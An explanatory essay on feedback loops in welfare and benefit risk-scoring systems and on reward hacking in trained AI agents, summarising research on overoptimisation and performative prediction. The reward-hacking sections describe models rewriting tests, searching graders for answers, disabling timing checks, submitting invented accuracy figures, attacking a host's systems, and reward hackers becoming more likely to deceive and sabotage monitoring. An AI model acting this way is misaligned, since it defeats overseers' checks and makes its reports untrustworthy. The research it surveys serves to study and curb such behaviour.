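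Neither system learned from its results, so neither could develop a bias through retraining. The tax and wage records were broadly correct, but the arithmetic was wrong from the first day. A milder kind of feedback was still possible in how officials judged the schemes. The schemes counted people who didn't reply as debtors or fraudsters, and officials could see a growing total of debts as a sign of success.

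### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case is harder to classify because several things went wrong at once. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should examine. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff who received a high-scoring application got no explanation of the score.

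A separate rule caused most of the financial damage. If parents couldn't document part of their childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. This rule would have ruined families no matter how the authority had selected them. Officials also treated many parents as deliberate fraudsters because of minor paperwork mistakes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

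Using nationality as an input was a design decision, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory. That discrimination is well established, and a feedback loop may have added to it. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and Amnesty International argued in 2021 that it could reinforce its own bias as it learned. If officials examined more applications from foreign parents and found fault with paperwork in most files they opened, the records would come to link foreign nationality with fraud. Amnesty inferred this from the design and did not have the successive training sets that would show whether it happened.

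### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Outsiders have been able to examine Rotterdam's welfare model much more closely. The city used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 people on welfare, and those with the highest scores could face an investigation. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data and published their analysis in 2023. The model used 315 characteristics, including caseworkers' subjective notes on people's behaviour and appearance, and it had learned from 12,707 past investigations. It gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and those who spoke little Dutch.

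Those 12,707 people were not a representative sample of everyone on welfare, so selective labels biased the model's training data from the start. To show a feedback loop as well, researchers would need successive versions of the training file and a record of which investigations the model had prompted. The published analysis covers one version, and its findings would be the same whether or not an earlier model had prompted any of the investigations.

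Amsterdam knew about Rotterdam's problems and tried to avoid them. Its Smart Check model used only 15 characteristics, left out nationality and gender, and learned from about 3,400 earlier investigations. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The city then reweighted the training cases until the difference largely disappeared.

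In 2023 Amsterdam tested the corrected Smart Check model on roughly 1,600 real applications over three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city then dropped the model. Smart Check can't be an example of a learned loop, because the model was never trained on applications it had flagged. The pilot does show that correcting old investigation files may not correct a model's behaviour on new applicants.

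### Universal Credit advances

Britain's model for Universal Credit advances has the conditions for a feedback loop, since DWP retrains it on past outcomes. The department withholds the training data, so readers can't tell from its technical record whether a loop operated. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) counted 17 withheld fields.

The most important missing detail is how the department treats an advance that nobody checked. If it leaves such cases out, the model resembles the office in the first example, where excessive suspicion corrects itself. If it records them as honest, where staff checked in the past can determine future scores. The effect could be large because confirmed cases are so rare. In a letter to the committee, DWP put the model's direct savings at less than £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused.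 Trendall calculates that these refusals, about 2,300 a year, are less than 0.2 percent of all advances. If the training set assumed every unchecked advance was honest, it would contain those few refusals and more than a million presumed honest requests a year.

The department could use its random sample of requests to see what the model misses. Its model does about three times better than random checks, which is reassuring because the model in the invented benefits office did worse than random. But that figure doesn't show how much fraud gets through. If the random sample represents all requests, a model that flagged 5 percent of them would catch only about 15 percent of those that staff would refuse. The department withholds the share its model actually flags. The record doesn't show whether the random cases are also used in training.

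The model's over-referral of older applicants and non-UK nationals looks more like a fault in the data or design than a feedback loop. When MPs asked about it at the hearing, Couling explained that pensioners can't normally claim Universal Credit but can if their partner is below pension age, and that the model flags these unusual but legitimate couples. One MP pointed out that the problem began at age 45, and Couling replied that pensioners can have much younger partners. That may account for some cases, but it seems a weak explanation for a whole age group.

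Couling gave a similar explanation for nationality, saying that some people from abroad can't claim and that the model also flags those who can. The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, reports that DWP used data to assure it that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. Both accounts can be true if the model picks up nationality through other characteristics of the claim.

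The pattern of refusals supports this reading. Officials refused older applicants' requests less often than the model predicted, whereas a self-confirming loop would have produced many referrals and many refusals. If the department trained the next version on these results, it should have given older people lower risk scores. The loop is harder to rule out where referrals and refusals are both higher. DWP found this pattern for couples and for people who reported an illness, and called it a good outcome. A model that had learned officials' existing prejudices would produce the same pattern, even though staff don't see the score.

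A disparity's persistence also does not identify its cause. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported an earlier internal analysis that found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* describes similar findings for the department's pilot models. Either a feedback loop or an unchanged fault in the data could keep such disparities going for years. Comparing the model before and after retraining would help distinguish these causes. Trendall reported in April 2026 that the department planned to give details of the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment". That assessment is the subject of DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which the committee published in September.

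### Choosing which Universal Credit claims to review

Advances are a small part of the benefit system. Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct, are a far larger operation. Officials told the Public Accounts Committee that about 6,000 people, nearly half of them working for a contractor, had reviewed 900,000 cases in the previous year. Staff were now finding an error in about 28 percent of reviews, up from around 20 percent. At that rate, 900,000 reviews would identify about 250,000 incorrect claims for a model to learn from, compared with about 2,300 refused advances a year.

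The history of these reviews shows that such labels depend heavily on how staff check claims. The department suspended some checks during the pandemic and reviewed the claims afterwards. Couling was puzzled that staff found so little fraud. The department's analysts explained that they checked claims in much more detail when estimating fraud nationally, using a sample of normally about 20,000 cases. Couling then had the reviews adopt the analysts' method, and attributed the later rise in the success rate to fuller reviews and more experienced staff. A model that learned from the earlier, quicker reviews would have treated many incorrect claims as correct. This bias in the data would exist even if staff had picked every claim by hand.

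At the December 2025 hearing, Couling called the department's use of machine learning exploratory and doubted whether it could tackle fraud at all, because fraudsters don't follow open patterns. The department had models for undeclared partners and self-employed earnings, and Couling expected to deploy them to see whether they deserved a wider trial. Within a year, the department was testing the model IBTimes UK reported on in November 2026, which selects claims for review.

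Four weeks before that report, the government answered a written question from Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, about this kind of system. He had asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of the referrals were upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. In the answer, which UK Parliament published on 22 October, the government denied that such models refer claims directly for fraud investigation and gave none of these figures. It listed Targeted Case Reviews separately, as a way to check the accuracy of claims at risk of being incorrect.

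The answer and the November report can both be true if selecting a claim for an accuracy review doesn't count as referring it for a fraud investigation. The distinction matters to claimants because a review need not imply any suspicion of dishonesty. But it doesn't affect a model that learns from the results, because reviews and investigations both produce labels, while claims that nobody reviews remain unlabelled.

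Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reported that the department's AI would identify fraud using details from historical cases. If the review model works this way, its first version will have learned mainly from claims that staff selected without it, so an unfair pattern in its early choices would suggest a problem in those older records. After several rounds of retraining on reviews that the model itself selected, the same pattern could come from the older records or from the model's own selections. The department could still tell which if it recorded how each claim was selected for review.

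## How trained agents exploit their rewards

Reinforcement learning can reward a failure and so make it more likely, as it did with the boat in the lagoon. A benefits office that stops checking one type of claim can also miss fraud for years, but nothing in its procedure rewards missing it.

### When a reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. A proxy is hackable if the agent has some pair of policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

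$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the score but makes the real result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

An unhackable proxy is harder to write than it sounds. Suppose a programming agent has four possible policies, the last of which mixes two of the others at random. Its tests give one point for a complete program and nothing for anything less.

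| Policy | True value | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes a complete program | 10 | 1 |
| Always writes a partial program | 6 | 0 |
| Writes nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Complete program one time in ten, otherwise nothing | 1 | 0.1 |

With only the first three policies, the tests are unhackable. They give a partial program the same score as no program, but no switch between these policies raises the score while lowering the value. Adding the mixed policy in the last row makes the tests hackable. An agent that always writes partial programs can then raise its average score from 0 to 0.1 by gambling on complete ones, while the average value of its work falls from 6 to 1.

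Partial credit prevents reward hacking only if it exactly matches the relative value of a partial program. Suppose a complete program scores 1 and is worth 10, while a partial program is worth 6. If a partial program scores 0.5, an agent that writes only partial programs can raise its average score to 0.55 by completing 55 percent of its programs and writing nothing for the rest, but the average value falls from 6 to 5.5. If a partial program scores 0.7, an agent that completes 65 percent of its programs and writes nothing for the rest can raise its average score by writing only partial programs, but the average value falls from 6.5 to 6. Only a score of 0.6 rules out both switches. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for any environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies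 exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score.

The theorem matters less for an agent with a short, fixed list of policies, because there is then always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. An agency choosing between five finished models is in a similar position, though its performance figure may not be such a proxy. The definition also counts a harmful switch between policies even if training would never produce it. Hackability is therefore relevant to whether the measure differs from the aim and whether the system can influence the measure, but not to whether training favours that influence.

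### How much optimisation a proxy can take

Companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. It is the closest counterpart here to a risk score, since both learn from past human judgements and then guide later decisions. To see when training starts to do harm, researchers need to know the true reward, which nobody does for most real tasks. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used one large reward model in place of the people whose preferences matter and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as proxies.

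They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the true score could rise and then fall while the proxy score kept rising. Best-of-$n$ sampling doesn't train the language model, so selection alone can cause the decline. The same might happen when an agency picks whichever of several models looks best.

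Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero if the answers have the same probabilities as before and grows as they drift away. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the true score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ how fast the proxy's errors eat into them. For best-of-$n$, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

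Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, and the score and noise follow bell curves with the same variance, then half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true score. The true score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy but never drops. The proxy's errors must have followed a different pattern. Some flawed proxies don't lead to a decline either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every answer's score by the same amount, which still ranks the answers correctly.

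Later research has extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data behind the proxy. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the largest possible average gain is

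$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data and $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given question. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ beats the average by only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further drift cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimisation. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about a fifth if every answer suits every question. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, this square-root-of-a-logarithm rule accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

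Developers can also update the proxy during training, much as an agency retrains a risk score. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tried this with a proxy that learned only from a stronger model's numerical scores. Each update corrected the proxy, but the language model overoptimised it again within 200 training steps. A proxy that also learned from the stronger model's written feedback was less prone to overoptimisation.

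### Flawed rewards, rewritten tests and cheating after training

The boat exploited a flawed reward, because the game counted points correctly but points were the wrong thing to count. An agent can instead tamper with the way its reward is computed, for example by rewriting the program that grades it. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary imprecise, since a reward could in principle account for the effects of tampering.

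*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small environment where the difference is visible. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. One file contains the puzzle and another the test, and the model can change both. Training rewards the model for passing the test, while the researchers separately check its answer against the original puzzle. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, trained only by reinforcement learning, learned to cheat on about 60 percent of puzzles, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model first trained on worked examples cheated on 96 percent, almost always by rewriting the test so that everything passed.

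The worked examples explain much of the second result, because the 7-billion-parameter model did not learn to cheat without them. They came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and the researchers had kept only those that passed the test. About 1.2 percent, or fewer than 200 of 15,599, had passed by cheating. The test can't be used to filter out examples that pass it by cheating, just as a benefits agency can't use its officials' decisions to filter out their mistakes. However, a Llama model of similar size hardly ever cheated after training on the same examples.

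*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a harmless case in which reward hacking and a feedback loop occurred together. OpenAI had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with this reward model mentioned such creatures more often. OpenAI then trained new models on those models' answers, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

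Models can also cheat after training, when no reward is at stake. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) calls this deployment-time specification gaming. The usual explanation is that training rewarded similar behaviour on similar tasks. If so, the incentive lay in those earlier tasks, and an operator who looks only at the present one won't find it.

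Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort cases of reward hacking by what the model exploits. A model may give its answers features that evaluators like, such as length or flattery. It may also reach an answer by a shortcut and invent the reasoning, exploit its judge's biases, or alter the tests and tools around the task. They present these behaviors as escalating in that order as models become more capable. The result in *Countdown-Code* fits that order poorly, because a model with only 7 billion parameters rewrote its tests.

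### Cheating on programming tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) brought the problem wide attention. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated on tasks in software and AI research. In one task, o3 had to write a program that did a calculation quickly. It wrote code that searched the running grader for the correct answer, returned that answer, and disabled a step the grader needed to measure how long the program took.

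METR found cheating in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or roughly 30 percent. o3 eventually cheated in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that cheating was easier on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder.

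Telling the model not to cheat had little effect. On one task it planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs with the original instructions, 80 percent with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95 percent with a request to use methods the designer had probably intended. With 20 runs per prompt, the differences could be due to chance. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. The model could therefore classify the plan correctly when asked, but its answers don't show that it made any such judgement while writing the code.

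*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four companies on longer tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each task could be done honestly but also allowed shortcuts. One task was to find certain records in a large log. In one run, o3 noticed the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a predictive model. It read the checking script, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

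Cheating rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for R1-Zero. All 13 models cheated more on harder versions of the jobs, which had more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0 to 1.8 percent, and o3's from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. In jobs with several chained steps, cheating rose sharply at the fifth step, the first that the model could not check for itself. Stricter checks and restricted file access cut the average cheating rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, with almost no loss in completed work.

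The smallest rates are rough. Thaman describes 10 six-step jobs per family for each model, or 60 steps. A single exploit in 60 steps would be a rate of 1.7 percent, yet the results include rates of 0.4 percent for a whole family.

More recent cases are more serious. Rogero cites a June 2026 analysis in which Cursor, which makes a programming tool, judged that 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes on one coding benchmark came from looking up a known solution. In July, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. Findings differ on whether more capable models cheat more often.

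### What reinforcement learning adds

R1-Zero's high rate of cheating can be compared with that of DeepSeek's V3, which has the same architecture and initial training. V3 then learned mainly from example answers, whereas R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning immediately after that initial stage. V3 cheated in 0.6 percent of Thaman's runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent, and R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families of jobs. Because all their later training differed, Thaman calls the comparison observational and doesn't attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning.

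Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made four such comparisons in eight settings, five of which involved no programming. In the sales setting, a model is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale. In the data-entry setting, the file describing one task is empty, and the output check accepts any answer in the right format. In another setting, an email assistant must decide whether its user should read a colleague's recommendation to switch to a better assistant.

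In all four pairs, the model with more reinforcement learning exploited the settings 32 to 170 percent more often. The smallest increase came from a pair whose earlier model had already been trained on the reasoning of other trained models. The average increase was 301 percent in the programming settings and 43 percent in the others. The researchers suggest that the increase was larger in programming because much of the models' training consisted of it. Some of the increase may reflect greater competence, since the earlier models often couldn't get far enough in the complicated settings to cheat. DeepSeek's R1, a different model from R1-Zero, had a rate only 56 percent above V3's, so Thaman's 23-fold gap is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

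The customer service setting is the closest to a benefits office. The model is supposed to end every conversation by sending the customer a link to rate its performance. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one. An agent that withholds the link from angry customers creates selective labels, because the company sees ratings only from customers who were likely to be pleased. Unlike a benefits office with too few staff, the agent gains from the missing data, because leaving out low ratings improves its overall rating.

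Learning to reward hack may also lead to other harmful behaviour. According to Rogero, Anthropic found in a November 2025 study that models which learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Risk-scoring systems have no obvious counterpart to this, because they output only a number, whatever errors they have learned.

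### Loopholes in public rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studies reward hacking using public regulations instead of the tests or games used in other experiments. Its benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated settings. Thirty-two recreate real rules, on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and drug patents, as they stood before certain known loopholes were closed. Another 20 are made-up institutions with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those institutions to fictional worlds, where what a model has read about real institutions helps it less.

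Training in each setting goes as follows:

1. The model reads the rules, its role and a points scheme, and writes a plan for scoring as many points as possible. It can't see which actions the simulator recognises or what they lead to.
2. A second language model translates the plan into actions, works out the consequences and adds up the points.
3. A plan that breaks the current rules earns no reward. The others earn more the higher they rank among the six plans in that round, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
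4. If a plan uses a loophole, the system writes a new rule against it, which the model sees in the next round.

The model gets ten rounds, for a total of 60 plans, and nobody tells it to look for loopholes. In the historical settings, its plans covered 61 percent of the loopholes that authorities later closed, and 91 percent of the strategies it found matched a real amendment. Liu and colleagues also tested methods that don't train the model, using the same number of plans. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

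| Method | Historical | Made-up | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plans at once, no training | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules, no training | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Combining and altering the best plans, no training | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

These figures support a narrower claim than the paper's title. Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in real rules, but a model without this training found over half of them when asked for a high score, and it did better than the trained model in the fictional worlds. Much of the ability evidently existed before the training. The historical loopholes are public knowledge, so the models' pretraining data may have included them. Training seems to affect how far a model exploits loopholes more than whether it finds them. In a setting about social media engagement, the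 trained model's best score was about 25 times the best score from repeated prompting.

Liu and colleagues found that the model couldn't reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher, which makes it less likely that the model was exploiting the simulator instead of the rules. They also used a language model to match plans to amendments, and its matches agreed with human judgements in 93 of 100 cases.

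One setting awards a point for every dollar saved on airline tickets and 50 points for arriving. The model's plan included "hidden city" tickets, where a traveller books a cheaper flight that connects in the city they want to reach and skips the last leg. Travellers would carry only hand luggage, since checked bags go on to the final stop, and would not link a frequent flyer account. Liu and colleagues count this one plan as matching nine of the ten real amendments. That result is impressive, though listing many tactics gave the plan more chances to match.

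Whether this is reward hacking depends on whose aim counts. The points reward cheap travel, which the traveller wants, and the plan delivers it. It defeats only the airline's purpose. The term fits better where the score is the government's own proxy. In the example that the researchers wrote as a template for the made-up settings, a regional school system's graduation rate rises because schools persuade weak pupils to leave. A plan like that satisfies all three tests. It would also corrupt the records that an early warning system such as Wisconsin's learns from, so reward hacking by one system could produce bad training data for another.

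In the drug patent setting, the rules the system wrote in response to the model's plans roughly followed American history. The first stopped brand-name companies from repeatedly using a 30-month delay against the same generic competitor, as Congress did in 2003. The next rules restricted paying competitors to stay off the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later rules resembled bills that Congress has not passed. This is a single case, and the model may have been reproducing the order of the reforms from its training data.

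Standard safeguards did little in these experiments. Models often refused when the researchers asked outright for a loophole, but almost never when asked for a high score. Making the penalties in the points scheme 20 times as large delayed the first loophole but didn't much change how many the model found, presumably because a plan that complies with the rules avoids most penalties.

New rules had a more mixed effect. Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five of the historical settings. The model kept finding loopholes, 65 of them in the airline setting alone, and its later plans often kept the old trick but described it in more compliant-sounding language. Still, the accumulated rules made exploitation much harder. The best scores mostly came early, and by the last round no plan passed the checks in four of the five settings, though Liu and colleagues describe the contest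 between loopholes and rules as one that never settles.

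## Whether anything in a feedback loop seeks the distorted result

The boat ended up in the lagoon because its training rewarded every target it hit there. A forecaster can also improve its score by changing the thing it forecasts. The hypothetical employment office would have had its lowest error if it had told employers that nobody in the group would find work, but retraining never led it to make that forecast. How closely a feedback loop resembles reward hacking depends largely on why retraining didn't lead to that forecast, and on how small a change would lead an agency to make it.

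### Incentives that training ignores

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this problem experimentally. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own behaviour. The shift can be welcome, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions makes its own predictions wrong by preventing them. It is worrying when it improves the learner's score in a way the designers did not intend, as when a news recommender becomes more accurate because its least predictable readers have left.

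They distinguish three properties of an incentive that people often confuse. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

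The recommender has an incentive to drive readers away if some types of reader are easier to predict than others. This incentive stays hidden if training uses only each reader's next click, because losing the reader later does not affect that click. Even if the incentive is revealed, the recommender may not pursue it, for instance because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people away. Hiding the incentive does not prevent the recommender from driving readers away by accident.

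### A worse forecast that makes later targets easier

In the prediction test, a learner forecasts two random numbers each round. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. But if the forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number is exactly zero in the next round instead of varying.

Suppose each number normally has a variance of 1. A learner that always forecasts zero has an average squared error of 2 per round across both numbers. A learner that always forecasts slightly above 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the first, so this deliberately bad forecast cuts the total error by more than a third.

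Ordinary training adjusts a forecast in the direction that would have reduced the error it just made. For the second number, this adjustment always pulls the forecast back towards zero on average. The reduction in error on the first number comes one round later and does not affect the adjustment. As expected, ordinary training almost never led to the bad forecast.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second procedure that selects among learners. They used population-based training, which works as follows:

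1. Many learners train side by side, each in its own copy of the task.
2. After a set number of rounds, the outer loop compares their errors in the latest round.
3. It overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.
4. It randomly alters settings such as the learning rate, and training resumes.

Because the targets are random, a learner's second forecast sometimes strays above 0.5. That learner then gets a first number that is easy to predict, so it looks good when the learners are compared and is more likely to be copied. With large populations, the learners often ended up making the bad forecast, even though the performance measure was still squared error. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain a learner that has strayed far enough, and with shorter intervals between selections.

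In a second test, an agent plays a game against its past self. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. The training algorithm optimizes only the current reward, so it should produce defection, and it did when used alone. Adding population-based training often produced cooperation, as did a different outer loop that added up rewards over several rounds.

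A simple form of Q-learning failed this test without any outer loop. It keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action. An agent that mostly repeats its last action mostly sees the reward for cooperating after it has cooperated, which is 0, and for defecting after it has defected, which is −0.5. Cooperating therefore looks better on average, even though defecting always brings a higher reward in the current round. In 10 of 30 runs the agent ended up mostly cooperating, though only from a starting point that the researchers had arranged. An agency could make the same mistake if it compared average results under two policies without adjusting for the conditions that each policy had created.

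The proposed remedy is context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the task after each round. If a learner's forecast lowers its current score but makes the next round easier, a rival gets the easier round, so the first learner ranks lower in the next comparison. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

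### A recommender that changes its readers

The remedy failed in a more complicated setting. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a reader will click, and the site puts one article at the top. Seeing that article makes readers of that type more interested in similar articles. It also makes them more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interests them.

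The readership drifted even under ordinary training, because the researchers had built drift into the simulation. Within a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The researchers then trained 20 recommenders at a time and selected for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, accuracy rose sooner, the readership changed faster, and readers' interests changed both faster and further than under ordinary training. When accuracy was below 60 percent, there was less drift with selection than without it, and there was more only at higher accuracies.

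This is the most useful experiment for the comparison with public agencies because it contains both failures. The run without selection is a plain feedback loop. Selection favours recommenders whose readers have become easy to predict, even though the outer loop compares only accuracy figures. The final readership could look much the same in both runs, so an observer who saw only the end of a run might not be able to tell which failure had occurred.

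Context swapping had no noticeable effect on the drift under selection, and without selection it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting, because the copies of the site grow apart and a recommender that fits one copy's readers keeps being moved to different readers. They acknowledge that the setting is crude, and the effect of selection appeared only when readers' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

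### The term that retraining leaves out

The same difference appears in the mathematics of forecasting. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as squared error, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts that do affect the outcome.

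Let $f(p)$ be the true probability of an event after the forecaster announces $p$. For a yes-or-no event, any smooth rule of this kind gives a forecast $p$ the expected score $G(p) + g(p)(q-p)$ when the true probability is $q$, where $G$ is a curve that bends upward and $g$ is its slope. Putting $f(p)$ in place of $q$ and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,S\big(p, f(p)\big) = \underbrace{g'(p)\,\big(f(p)-p\big)}_{\text{accuracy}} + \underbrace{g(p)\,f'(p)}_{\text{influence}}$$

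The accuracy term is zero at an honest forecast, one that equals the probability it brings about. The influence term is zero there only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the event, or if $g(p)$ is zero, which for squared error means a forecast of one half. So the forecaster can usually score higher by moving away from the honest forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, some worlds have exactly one honest forecast but another forecast that scores higher. They also show that, under mild conditions on how worlds vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it lies at an extreme.

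For example, suppose the honest forecast is 0.7, and each four-percentage-point increase in the forecast raises the true rate by one point. If forecasts are scored by squared error, the best-scoring forecast is 0.8, even though the true rate is then only 0.725. The forecaster misreports by 7.5 points to reduce its expected error from 0.21 to 0.205.

In 948 randomly generated worlds with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the truth, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. With two outcomes, some scoring rules can make this misreporting arbitrarily small, but they do so by making accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can keep it below a certain level in every world where forecasts have a given amount of influence.

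Treutlein and Hudson's *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* considers a forecaster that uses a stop-gradient, a programming instruction that makes it adjust its forecast as though $f(p)$ were a constant. This removes the influence term, and the remaining accuracy term moves the forecast towards $f(p)$. If the process settles, it normally settles on a forecast that comes true.

Retraining has a built-in stop-gradient because the agency fits each new model to data it has already collected, without accounting for how the model's predictions will change later data. This is why the employment office ended at a self-consistent forecast rather than the one with the lowest error. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, retraining involves learning but not steering.

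A feedback loop can produce a bad result even when nothing in it seeks that result. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their formula, only forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent match the probability of a run that they produce. If the newspaper simply keeps retraining the AI, a first forecast below 60 percent moves to 10, and one above 60 moves to 90. A first forecast just above 60 percent can therefore ruin the bank. The procedure doesn't favor that outcome, and under squared error the forecasts of 10 and 90 percent have the same expected score.

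The influence term also returns easily. Treutlein and Hudson point out that it does so if the developer uses policy gradients, a standard way to train reinforcement learning agents, because these estimate how the whole score responds to a change in behaviour. It also returns if the developer searches over training settings and keeps those with the best accumulated score, which is a form of Krueger's outer loop. An agent in a game needs the influence term, since the boat can't win anything without changing its position. The boat learns to steer through this term, and also learns to go to the lagoon through it.

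### Setting two forecasters against each other

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) looks for a way to remove the incentive, whereas a stop-gradient hides it. His first example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the real risk is 90 percent without this care and 20 percent with it. Repeated retraining makes the prediction swing back and forth across the threshold. A forecaster that maximises its score reports exactly 70 percent, so these patients don't get the extra care and nine in ten of them die.

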